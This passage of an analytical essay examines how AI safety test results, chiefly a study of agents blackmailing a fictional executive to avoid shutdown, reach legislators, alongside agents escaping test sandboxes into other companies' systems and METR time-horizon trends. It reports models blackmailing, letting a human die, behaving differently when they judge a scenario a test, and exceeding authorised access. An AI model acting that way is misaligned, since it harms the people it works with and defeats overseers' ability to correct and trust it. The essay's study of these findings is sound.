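| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | not shown |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | not shown |

Anthropic calls the lethal version "extremely contrived". It also ran a control version of the blackmail test, in which nobody threatened the agent and its aims didn't conflict with the company's. None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. If each model had 100 samples there too, its true blackmail rate could still be as high as 3%.

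Each of these percentages comes from 100 samples of a single prompt, which the researchers had chosen because it worked, so it applies only to that prompt. To estimate how often office agents will blackmail people, we would also need to know how often they face a similar dilemma. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real use and thought it unlikely that any of its exact scenarios would occur.

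Comparing versions of the experiment is more informative. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero when it had no goal to defend, so self-preservation is a poor explanation for its behavior. Claude Opus 4 mostly continued to blackmail. Adding an instruction not to use people's private affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%, which is still far too high for anyone to rely on such an instruction.

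### The objection that the test was contrived

A sceptic can say that the scenario is too artificial to teach us anything, because it gives the model a secret, a deadline and only one way to avoid being replaced, as in a thriller with a predictable plot. The AISI researchers who compared this field with ape-language studies objected to it on similar grounds.

Anthropic replies in part that it wanted to find out whether a model would ever choose harm over failure, which a test with an easy way out can't show. The company also checked whether the model behaves this way because it recognises a test. In 500 samples, it asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was an evaluation or real. The model classified it as an evaluation in 64.8% of samples and as real in 21.4%, and was noncommittal in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the samples it classified as real and 6.5% of those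 it classified as an evaluation.

This counts against the sceptical view that models blackmail because they recognise the scenario as a game, although Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives it. The same figures also support the sceptic. The model judged the scenario to be a test three times as often as it judged it to be real, so it apparently found the story contrived too. A short instruction to consider whether it was in a test also cut its blackmail rate from at least 86% to between 16% and 30% across all 500 samples. The exact figure depends on how often it blackmailed in the samples where it didn't commit to either judgement.

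I think the reply succeeds if the test is used to show that models can behave this way. Developers had trained these models not to, and in some circumstances the models did anyway. The reply doesn't justify relying on the percentages, which a few lines of text can evidently change by more than 50 points.

### The House hearing of 25 June 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told Congress about the test within days of the study. He testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing about why American AI must lead. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) describes the fictional company, the replacement and the affair. He says that Anthropic had produced the behavior in "an extreme experimental situation", that the behavior had not appeared in the real world, and that it was "emblematic of the kind of risk that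 powerful AI presents".

This is a careful illustration, but the argument Clark built on it is weaker. He wrote that America can manage this kind of risk at home but not in China, and recommended stricter export controls on chips, more federal testing of AI models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies.

The test supports federal testing fairly well, because it showed a company finding behavior it hadn't intended. It lends little support to export controls. The two Chinese models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, blackmailed less often than Claude Opus 4 in the main version, and Qwen3 hardly did it at all. Clark's testimony also included better evidence for export controls. An updated DeepSeek-R1 refused four of the 24 dangerous questions Anthropic asked it about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. That comparison is small, but it is about the difference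 between Chinese and American models that Clark was describing.

Faster adoption fits the test least well. Anthropic's own study advises caution about giving current models sensitive information with little human oversight, but Clark particularly wanted the intelligence agencies to use more AI. The two are compatible if people check what the models do. Clark didn't mention that condition in his opening statement, but he did in September, in his written answers to members' questions (*Questions for the Record*, Clark 2025).

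The official transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) records members' reactions to the test. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about it in Clark's newsletter. He described an AI that tried to blackmail its chief engineer, and stressed that this was an experiment. He was disturbed by the idea that his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data. He asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

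Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies "do this safety research and publish it openly", increasingly with the government's help. He added that Americans would not hear about it if Chinese models behaved the same way. Dunn then asked about AI systems that act normally for months before changing their behavior. After Clark explained how hard these are to detect, Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better".

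The blogger thezvi points out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark's answer doesn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. Publishing research makes Dunn more likely to hear about a dangerous assistant, but it doesn't by itself make his assistant safer.

Clark had the material to give Dunn a better answer. He could have said that no model blackmailed anyone when it faced no threat and had no conflicting goal, which is the situation most people's assistants are in. He could have added that 100 clean samples can't rule out a rare failure, and that it would be unwise to give an assistant both banking data and the freedom to act unchecked. But each member had five minutes, so it may be unfair to expect all this.

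Dunn was fairly well informed. He wasn't sure of the model's name and didn't mention that the researchers had removed the alternatives, but he knew that the blackmail happened in an experiment and asked how it applied to ordinary users.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, used the lethal version of the scenario. He said that Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, chose to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". He asked Clark to confirm this. Clark replied that Anthropic puts its models into extreme scenarios and sometimes sees actions that it then has to study. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes", and Clark agreed.

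The correct answer was yes, because some models had done it in the simulation. But a yes-or-no answer leaves out that the rates ranged from about zero to 94%, with two Claude models at opposite ends of that range. Krishnamoorthi's other demonstration had a similar weakness, because his staff had asked each model only one question. His poster showed that Claude had refused to write a blog post promoting eating disorders and that DeepSeek had agreed. Clark's 24 questions would have provided a sounder comparison.

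Observers noticed how seriously the members took the subject. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, described an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. One member, Dusty Johnson, suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". These reactions show alarm and interest, and the questions at the hearing suggest some knowledge. But none of the seven written questions members sent Clark afterwards returned to the blackmail test, though one concerned DeepSeek's willingness to answer questions on biological weapons.

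### How the test changed in later retellings

In February 2026, a far larger audience saw a clip of another Anthropic executive in an exchange much like Krishnamoorthi's. Green reports in *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*, a post on a personal blog, that Daisy McGregor, the company's UK policy chief, told a security forum called the Sydney Dialogue that a model might blackmail the engineer about to shut it off. When the host asked whether it had also been "ready to kill someone", McGregor answered "Yes yes" and called this a massive concern. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, posted the exchange on X, where it had 3.7 million views.

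McGregor's answer is almost the same as the one Clark gave Krishnamoorthi. Readers of the transcript can find the caveats in Clark's opening statement a few pages before his answer, but a short clip leaves out that kind of context. According to Green, McGregor acknowledged that these were controlled tests, though people didn't repeat that part. Anthropic had already published the information the previous year.

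Green concludes instead that companies should have to disclose worrying test results promptly and in plain language. He notes that new laws in California and New York require AI companies to report "critical safety incidents" but define these by actual harm. A test in which a model blackmails a fictional executive would probably not count. If he is right, legislators depend on companies to volunteer such results, as Anthropic did in a long document.

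The test came up again in the Senate in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with AI researchers. Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that one speaker described an AI whose task was to stay active until a set time. To avoid shutdown, it searched a company's emails, found an executive's affair and wrote a message to use it as leverage. The panel used the episode to show that an agent can find and exploit people's weaknesses without being told to.

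In this version, the agent's task undermines the lesson, because an agent told to stay active would partly be following instructions when it resisted shutdown. In Anthropic's study, the agent had either the goal of serving American interests or no goal, and the set time was when it would be shut down. The error may have come from the AI that wrote the summary rather than from the speaker. Either way, a legislator's aide who relied on the summary would have a worse example than the one Anthropic published.

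By then the example was about a year old, which is a long time for AI models. Anthropic's researchers returned to the problem in May with *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four more failures in simulated settings, in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers. These are more relevant to the models people now use, but an example about mislabeled data is less likely to hold people's attention than one about an affair.

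### A cyberattack shown to House members

Anthropic has also given a demonstration for legislators. Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), another AI-written summary, describes a bipartisan roundtable in the House in July 2025. A member of the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities showed a video of an AI model attacking a simulated network. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had based the network on that of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017.

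Like the train crash of 1984, this was a demonstration in the strict sense, but the presenter volunteered that the initial answer to whether Claude could do this by itself was "no, not out of the box". The model needed a special set of tools, which had taken substantial research to build.

One member asked how long the attack had taken, which matters because Anthropic had sped up the video. The presenter said it took well under an hour and cost about ten cents in model fees. Others asked who could get the tools, and he explained that the public could not easily use them.

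The ten-cent figure covers only the run, not the work of building the tools, so it is a fair estimate of what the next attack would cost somebody who already had them. The summary doesn't include the number of attempts behind the video or whether anybody was defending the simulated network. A model that succeeds in nine out of ten attempts is a more pressing problem than one that succeeds in one out of fifty, although fifty attempts would cost an attacker only five dollars.

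The demonstration supports a fairly narrow claim, that a model with expert-built tools can break into a copy of a network that human attackers had broken into before. The presenter used it to argue for testing models before release, using agents in cyber defence and keeping advanced AI development in the United States. He also mentioned a Defense Department award worth up to $200 million and a product for classified work. The presentation was probably part warning and part sales pitch, and some members may have been unsure which it was.

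On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about a real case. The company had disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated its tools to automate much of an espionage campaign. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing note for members of Congress, the attackers allegedly automated 80% to 90% of a campaign against about 30 organisations. According to the note, some researchers doubt whether the campaign was as successful or autonomous as reported. That doubt is a reason to hold an inquiry, since a committee can ask for evidence that the company has not published.

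### The letters of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments during cybersecurity exercises and got into other companies' systems. On 10 August, House Democrats wrote to both companies. They also called for hearings. Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, reports that 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic.

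The letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) concerns three incidents. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic attributed the incidents to faulty setup because the models believed the internet was simulated.

In 17 questions, the members ask when each incident began and ended, who was monitoring it, and what the models had been told to do. They want Anthropic to publish the logs. They also ask how many times in the past year a model inside the company acted outside its authorised environment, and how many of those events the company disclosed.

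These are much better questions than "did the AI kill the human?" One concerns the weakness of logs as evidence. The members point out that Anthropic's explanation seems to rest on the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic's own research found often leaves out what really drives a model. They ask whether the company tested the explanation in another way, for example by rerunning the tests with something changed. Whoever drafted this question understood the problem that the Village's viewers face when an agent narrates its own work.

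Two of the requests could be improved. Publishing complete logs might reveal how the models got into real companies' systems, so it would be safer to give the logs only to a few qualified reviewers. The members ask how many times models acted outside their limits, but they don't ask in how many runs the models had a chance to do so.

In a later assessment, Anthropic said it found the three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access. That is about one incident per 47,000 transcripts, but with only three incidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

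The AISI test found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, a rate almost 4,000 times as high as Anthropic's. The two figures measure different things, so they hardly conflict. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and counted any unsanctioned action online, whereas Anthropic included transcripts in which internet access was merely possible and counted only unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But a legislator could quote AISI's figure to make agents sound reckless, or Anthropic's to make them sound harmless.

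The members had also asked whether Anthropic now believed it had identified every unauthorised action. Its first disclosure was incomplete because the search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. Anthropic says it came across them while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, so the letter didn't prompt the discovery.

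An incident in which agents enter real companies' systems is a sound reason to open an inquiry, whether such incidents prove common or rare. In their letter, the members also call for federal rules to prevent similar incidents. That is defensible if the rules are measures such as monitoring tests as they happen, which would be sensible in either case. Stricter rules, such as a ban on some kinds of test, would first need answers from the investigation.

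### What official reports cite

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and audits for Congress, published a short guide to AI agents in September 2025. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) uses examples other than the Village and the shops. It cites a study in which the best agent completed about 30% of software development tasks by itself. Under unintended consequences, it reports that "in one test", AI agents tried to blackmail humans to avoid being shut down.

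The guide uses the blackmail as an illustration, in one sentence that doesn't mention that the company was fictional or that the scenario closed off the model's other options. The sentence is also accurate only for some models, since GPT-4.1 and several others did not blackmail anyone when shutdown was the only threat. The 30% figure is evidence of frequency, which is useful beside an alarming example, but such figures go out of date quickly, and a reader who found the guide today would underestimate current agents.

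The web text of GAO's guide doesn't mention the AI Village, Project Vend or Andon Labs. This is slightly surprising, because the guide lists managing inventory and staff schedules as something agents could do, and Anthropic's agent had been ordering stock for an office shop that spring. GAO also says many existing tests don't suit agents because they ignore how agents interact with the systems around them. Kapoor and colleagues later made much the same criticism of benchmarks.

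The Congressional Research Service's note on cyberattacks doesn't mention the public experiments either, though this is less surprising given its subject. It cites the espionage campaign and a competition run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, in which AI systems looked for and repaired software flaws. DARPA concluded that agents can do this faster than human teams in some cases. A competition is stronger evidence than a single staged attack because it has many entrants and agreed rules, but DARPA's conclusion is still only about what can happen.

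The most ambitious official source is the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped produce with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents have improved a great deal since. Their example of unintended model behaviour is a threat beginning "I can blackmail you", which one user reported receiving from an early chatbot.

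That is an anecdote, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as one, writing that it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. On whether people could lose control of AI systems, they conclude that there is still too little evidence to say how today's behavior would scale up. Unlike the viral clip or GAO's sentence, their passage gives officials both a vivid example and a plain statement of how little follows from it.

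A search of US congressional testimony and Congressional Research Service reports found no mention of the AI Village, Project Vend or Andon Labs. The search didn't cover British or European parliamentary debates, consultations or official reports, so legislators there may have discussed these experiments. It would also have missed private briefings and remarks that didn't name the company, such as a reference to a café in Sweden.

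### Other routes into policy

Legislators' examples often come from the press. The letter to Anthropic has three footnotes, which cite the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Guardian* and Anthropic's own announcement. For the AISI test, the members relied on the *Guardian* article and described the worst case, an agent that created fake online profiles to pressure a software maintainer. They didn't mention the number of runs, although it was public. According to Rozen, the letter to OpenAI drew on a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests.

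The press has also covered the boutique and the café, so legislators' offices could learn about the public experiments from news stories, as happened with the test incidents. Those stories would probably focus on details like the 120 eggs and leave out the accounts and logs.

Legislators also get examples from the companies. At the June 2025 hearing, Dunn's example of the blackmail test came from Clark's newsletter, and Krishnamoorthi had another, about Claude and a diary, from an earlier meeting with Clark. Anthropic had run the blackmail test, and Clark, its head of policy, had publicised it and then answered the questions about it. Anthropic also staged the cyberattack and disclosed the espionage campaign.

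A company that publishes its failures will supply more of the examples that legislators hear about. A legislator who has heard about all of these could easily conclude that Claude is the most dangerous model, even though the blackmail study found similar behavior in models from other companies. If disclosure mainly brings hostile letters, companies may disclose less. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because the more open companies would no longer be at a disadvantage.

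Agent experiments can also reach policy by a third route, through the people who work on them. Sayash Kapoor, first author on the paper about open-world evaluations, is also in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, and AISI provides much of the report's secretariat. Someone who has spent months reading agents' logs may give better advice on a chapter about reliability, even if the chapter never cites them. This influence is real but almost impossible to measure from documents.

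Perhaps the Village and the shops aren't relevant to the questions legislators have been asking, which have mostly been about national security and loss of control. An agent forgetting to order bread doesn't pose either risk. The experiments would be more relevant to a committee on small businesses or employment, which might want to know what happens when an agent hires people and loses its own attendance policy. They would be even more directly relevant to a local council deciding whether an AI can apply for a seating permit, though the officials surveyed about zoning wanted data from their own area.

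Someone could find out more fairly easily by interviewing the staff who drafted the August letters and GAO's guide, asking whether they had come across the Village, Project Vend or the café and, if so, why they had left them out. The organisers would need to make quite different changes if the staff had never heard of an experiment than if they had read about it but couldn't tell whether it was typical.

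## Early warning and false reassurance

Some researchers think that if the staff who drafted the August letters had never heard of the Village or the café, they missed something important, because public experiments may show what agents will soon be doing everywhere. But an official who reads about a café with 3,000 rubber gloves might conclude that agents are harmless, and still believe it after the models have improved.

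### The case for watching

Kapoor and colleagues describe open-world evaluations as an early warning system for policymakers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What an agent can do once under good conditions soon becomes cheap and common.
2. Institutions need time to prepare for this.
3. Public experiments show such abilities before other sources do.
4. Policymakers should therefore watch public experiments.

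Kapoor and colleagues' own iPhone app is a good example of how an experiment can give early warning. Someone who wanted to submit a hundred apps would only have to set up the agent once, so app stores could expect a lot of spam. Four weeks before publishing, the researchers gave this specific warning to Apple's security team, which could act on it.

The warning may have come late, though. Kapoor and colleagues mention that Apple's app reviews already seemed to be slowing, possibly because more people were using coding agents. If that was the cause, Apple could have learned this from its own review queue.

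The need for lead time is the least controversial part of the argument. A legislature that takes 18 months to pass a rule has to start before the problem is widespread. Kapoor and colleagues add that AI spreads through the economy more slowly than its abilities grow. This delay gives institutions some lead time even without a warning, so an early warning is most useful where adoption is quick, as with spam.

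### Time horizons

The best-known data on timing come from the evaluator METR, which measures an AI model's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and agents are usually several times faster when they succeed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a human. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

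| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

The November figure comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double five times in 18 months, so by the time our slow legislature has passed its rule, agents could be completing software tasks 32 times as long as those that prompted it.

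This factor depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days over the whole period it had studied, which would give factors of about 18 and 7 over 18 months. The earlier estimate of how quickly results go out of date was therefore outdated within a year.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the growth in horizons over 18 months anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold.

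Comparing horizons from different sets of tasks is also risky. METR changed its tasks between the last two rows of the table, so the doubling time of nearly eight months calculated from them may be unreliable. The old set could barely measure the newest models. In March, METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

### From one success to routine use

METR's curve gives a rough idea of how long it takes a rare success to become routine. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. On a logistic curve, each doubling of the horizon then doubles the odds of success on a given task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). An agent that succeeds one time in 20 has odds of 1 to 19, so its horizon must grow 19-fold before it has an even chance. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 15 months, and reaching a 95% success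 rate takes about another 15.

Real work probably follows a slower schedule. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and its ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The 80% horizon would then be about a fifteenth of the 50% horizon, which would stretch the first 15 months to about 30.

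Naam also finds that AI performance on real work is improving much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's data suggest. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from tasks nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

AI agents may also remain unable to do some tasks for longer than a smooth curve suggests. On tasks that take roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The claim that one success soon leads to many is therefore plausible for software, if "soon" means one to three years. There is much less evidence for other kinds of work.

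### Why the factor of 32 doesn't apply to shops

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that, as of March 2025, horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were about 50 times shorter than in other domains. That fits the Village's early trouble with the mouse.

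Running a shop or café for a year consists mostly of short jobs, such as reordering milk, so it isn't really a year-long task. METR would likewise count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because someone could easily split them up. An agent could be good at each short job and still forget last week's order when placing this week's.

A 32-fold increase in task length doesn't mean a 32-fold increase in profit, because better software skills won't lower the rent or increase demand for coffee in Stockholm.

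Multiplying time horizons is tricky even within software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The pace of progress may differ too. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. METR's update included some tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a magazine report, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Running a shop probably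 falls somewhere in between, because an agent can count its sales but may wait months to learn whether a decision was good.

### Who sees new abilities first?

Public experiments mostly use models that anyone can buy, in fairly simple scaffolds. Laboratories can try their own models with better tools, months before the public gets access. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Nobody could have learned this by watching the Village.

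The earliest warnings about AI research will come from laboratories, if they choose to share them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted part of the evidence. Legislators who want to see that part can't rely on a livestream and need to question the company, as House members did in August.

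Public experiments may well come first in testing whether an agent can manage baristas, which laboratories have less reason to test. Landymore reports that Mona set up the café's electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. A city that handles such permits could have learned in spring 2026 that it would soon receive applications from agents.

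Public experiments can also give early warning of bad behavior, but a warning is of little use if the people running the experiment don't act on it. The Village's logs showed agents sending false claims to strangers weeks before the email to Rob Pike. The organisers banned unsolicited emails only after he complained.

Officials who deal with permits, employment or consumer fraud have good reason to assign someone to follow public AI agent experiments. Those concerned with AI research or cyberattacks would usually do better to start with work from METR, AISI and the AI laboratories.

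### The case for false reassurance

The opposite argument also begins with a plausible observation about public experiments:

1. People remember the comic failures of AI agents.
2. Newer models soon overcome many of these failures.
3. Much of the audience never hears about the newer results.
4. The audience therefore keeps too low an estimate of what agents can do, and prepares too little.

The claim about memory has decent support. Graeber and colleagues found that people remember stories longer than statistics. The press also likes funny stories. Landymore opens by saying the café is going "about as well as you'd expect", and only later calls the agent "admirably competent" in many ways. Someone who read only the headline would know about the losses but not the permits.

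Models overcome some famous failures quickly. Claude once had trouble in Pokémon's Mt. Moon, but a newer Claude has since finished the game, so that failure no longer marks the limit of what agents can do.

Showing that people fail to update is harder. *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree* (Goldman, 2025) reported in August 2025 that speakers at a summit in Berkeley thought agents had a long way to go. Sherwin Wu, who led engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, said his "day-to-day work doesn't really feel that different with agents". Thirteen months later, OpenAI wrote that its researchers' daily work had changed substantially over the year.

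Wu, who worked on a different team from the researchers, was describing the present and may well have been right. But a reader who remembered only that agents had "a long way to go" could easily have taken this as a forecast and been surprised in 2026. The example shows how quickly a low estimate can become outdated. Wu was talking about his own work, so the example doesn't show that public experiments cause such estimates.

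People who follow the measurements closely revise their forecasts when new results arrive, sometimes too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

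That result also surprised Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In January 2026, her median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, this seemed much too low to her, and she guessed that it would be over 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast. The tasks had changed, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that people can overcorrect after underestimating AI.

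Evidence that officials have been falsely reassured is weaker still. The GAO's guide contains an outdated success rate, but that figure came from a study, not a comic failure. No legislator seems to have argued in public that agents are harmless because one ran a shop badly. At the House hearing in June 2025, the blackmail test left members more worried.

Old news can also make agents look better than they are, as InternetUA's outdated sales figures for the café did.

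A short survey could test the argument by asking people whether any AI model has finished Pokémon Red and, separately, whether they had heard about Claude getting stuck in the cave. If those who had heard the story were more likely to answer the first question wrongly than similar people who hadn't, that would be some evidence of false reassurance. The comparison would have to account for how closely people follow AI, since those who know the story probably read more about AI. Randomly choosing who reads the old story would avoid this problem.

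### The café as a hard case

The Stockholm café does not fit either argument well. Tuutti found that it was still losing money seven months after it opened. If the café was an early warning that agents would soon run profitable cafés, the warning was either wrong or very early.

The café doesn't fit the story of false reassurance well either. Someone who laughed at it in May and concluded that the agent couldn't run it at a profit was still right in November, after about two doublings in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. All 15 businesses that newer models ran in Andon Labs' December test also lost money, though they had only a few days to make any.

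However, both readings treat profit as a measure of the agent's ability. Mona might have become much better at ordering bread while the café lost customers for other reasons.

Tracking the parts of the job separately would be more useful. If Mona missed five wholesaler deadlines in the spring and none in the autumn, that would be a warning for people who do administrative work in cafés, whether or not the café made a profit. If it was still ordering gloves it didn't need in the autumn, the spring's low estimate would still be right for ordering. An official could reasonably believe both that agents can't yet run a café at a profit and that they can already do much of the manager's paperwork.

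### Dating results and repeating runs

Giving the model and the month with every cited result would be an easy improvement. "AI can't run a shop" sounds permanent, whereas "Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money running an office shop in spring 2025" leads readers to ask what has happened since. Landymore's headline names only "Google Gemini", which covers several generations of models. The month helps most readers more than the version number, since few know whether Opus 4.5 is newer than Sonnet 4.6.

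Readers can't tell from a result's date how much has changed since. On METR's current estimate, the software time horizon doubles in less than four months, so officials should look for a newer figure before relying on an old one. Nobody has a comparable estimate for cafés. People may also forget the date as readily as they forget statistics, and remember only the story about the gloves.

Repeating a run with a newer model is more informative, although the internet will have changed since the first run. If the developer still offers the old model, researchers can reduce this problem by running both models at the same time, with the same scaffold and budget.

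For the iPhone app, researchers could stop each run just before submitting the app to Apple, as the team did in its dry runs. At $25 or less per attempt, ten runs with each of two models would cost at most $500. Ten runs per model would reveal only a large improvement, such as from three successes to nine, and stopping before submission would leave Apple's response untested.

Andon Labs could test a newer model on some of the decisions Mona made at the café. It could give the model the same emails, stock list and notes that Mona had on a day in May, and have it draft orders without sending them. Suppliers wouldn't see the orders, so the test would work only for decisions that don't depend on their replies. It could show, for example, whether the newer model would also order 3,000 gloves.
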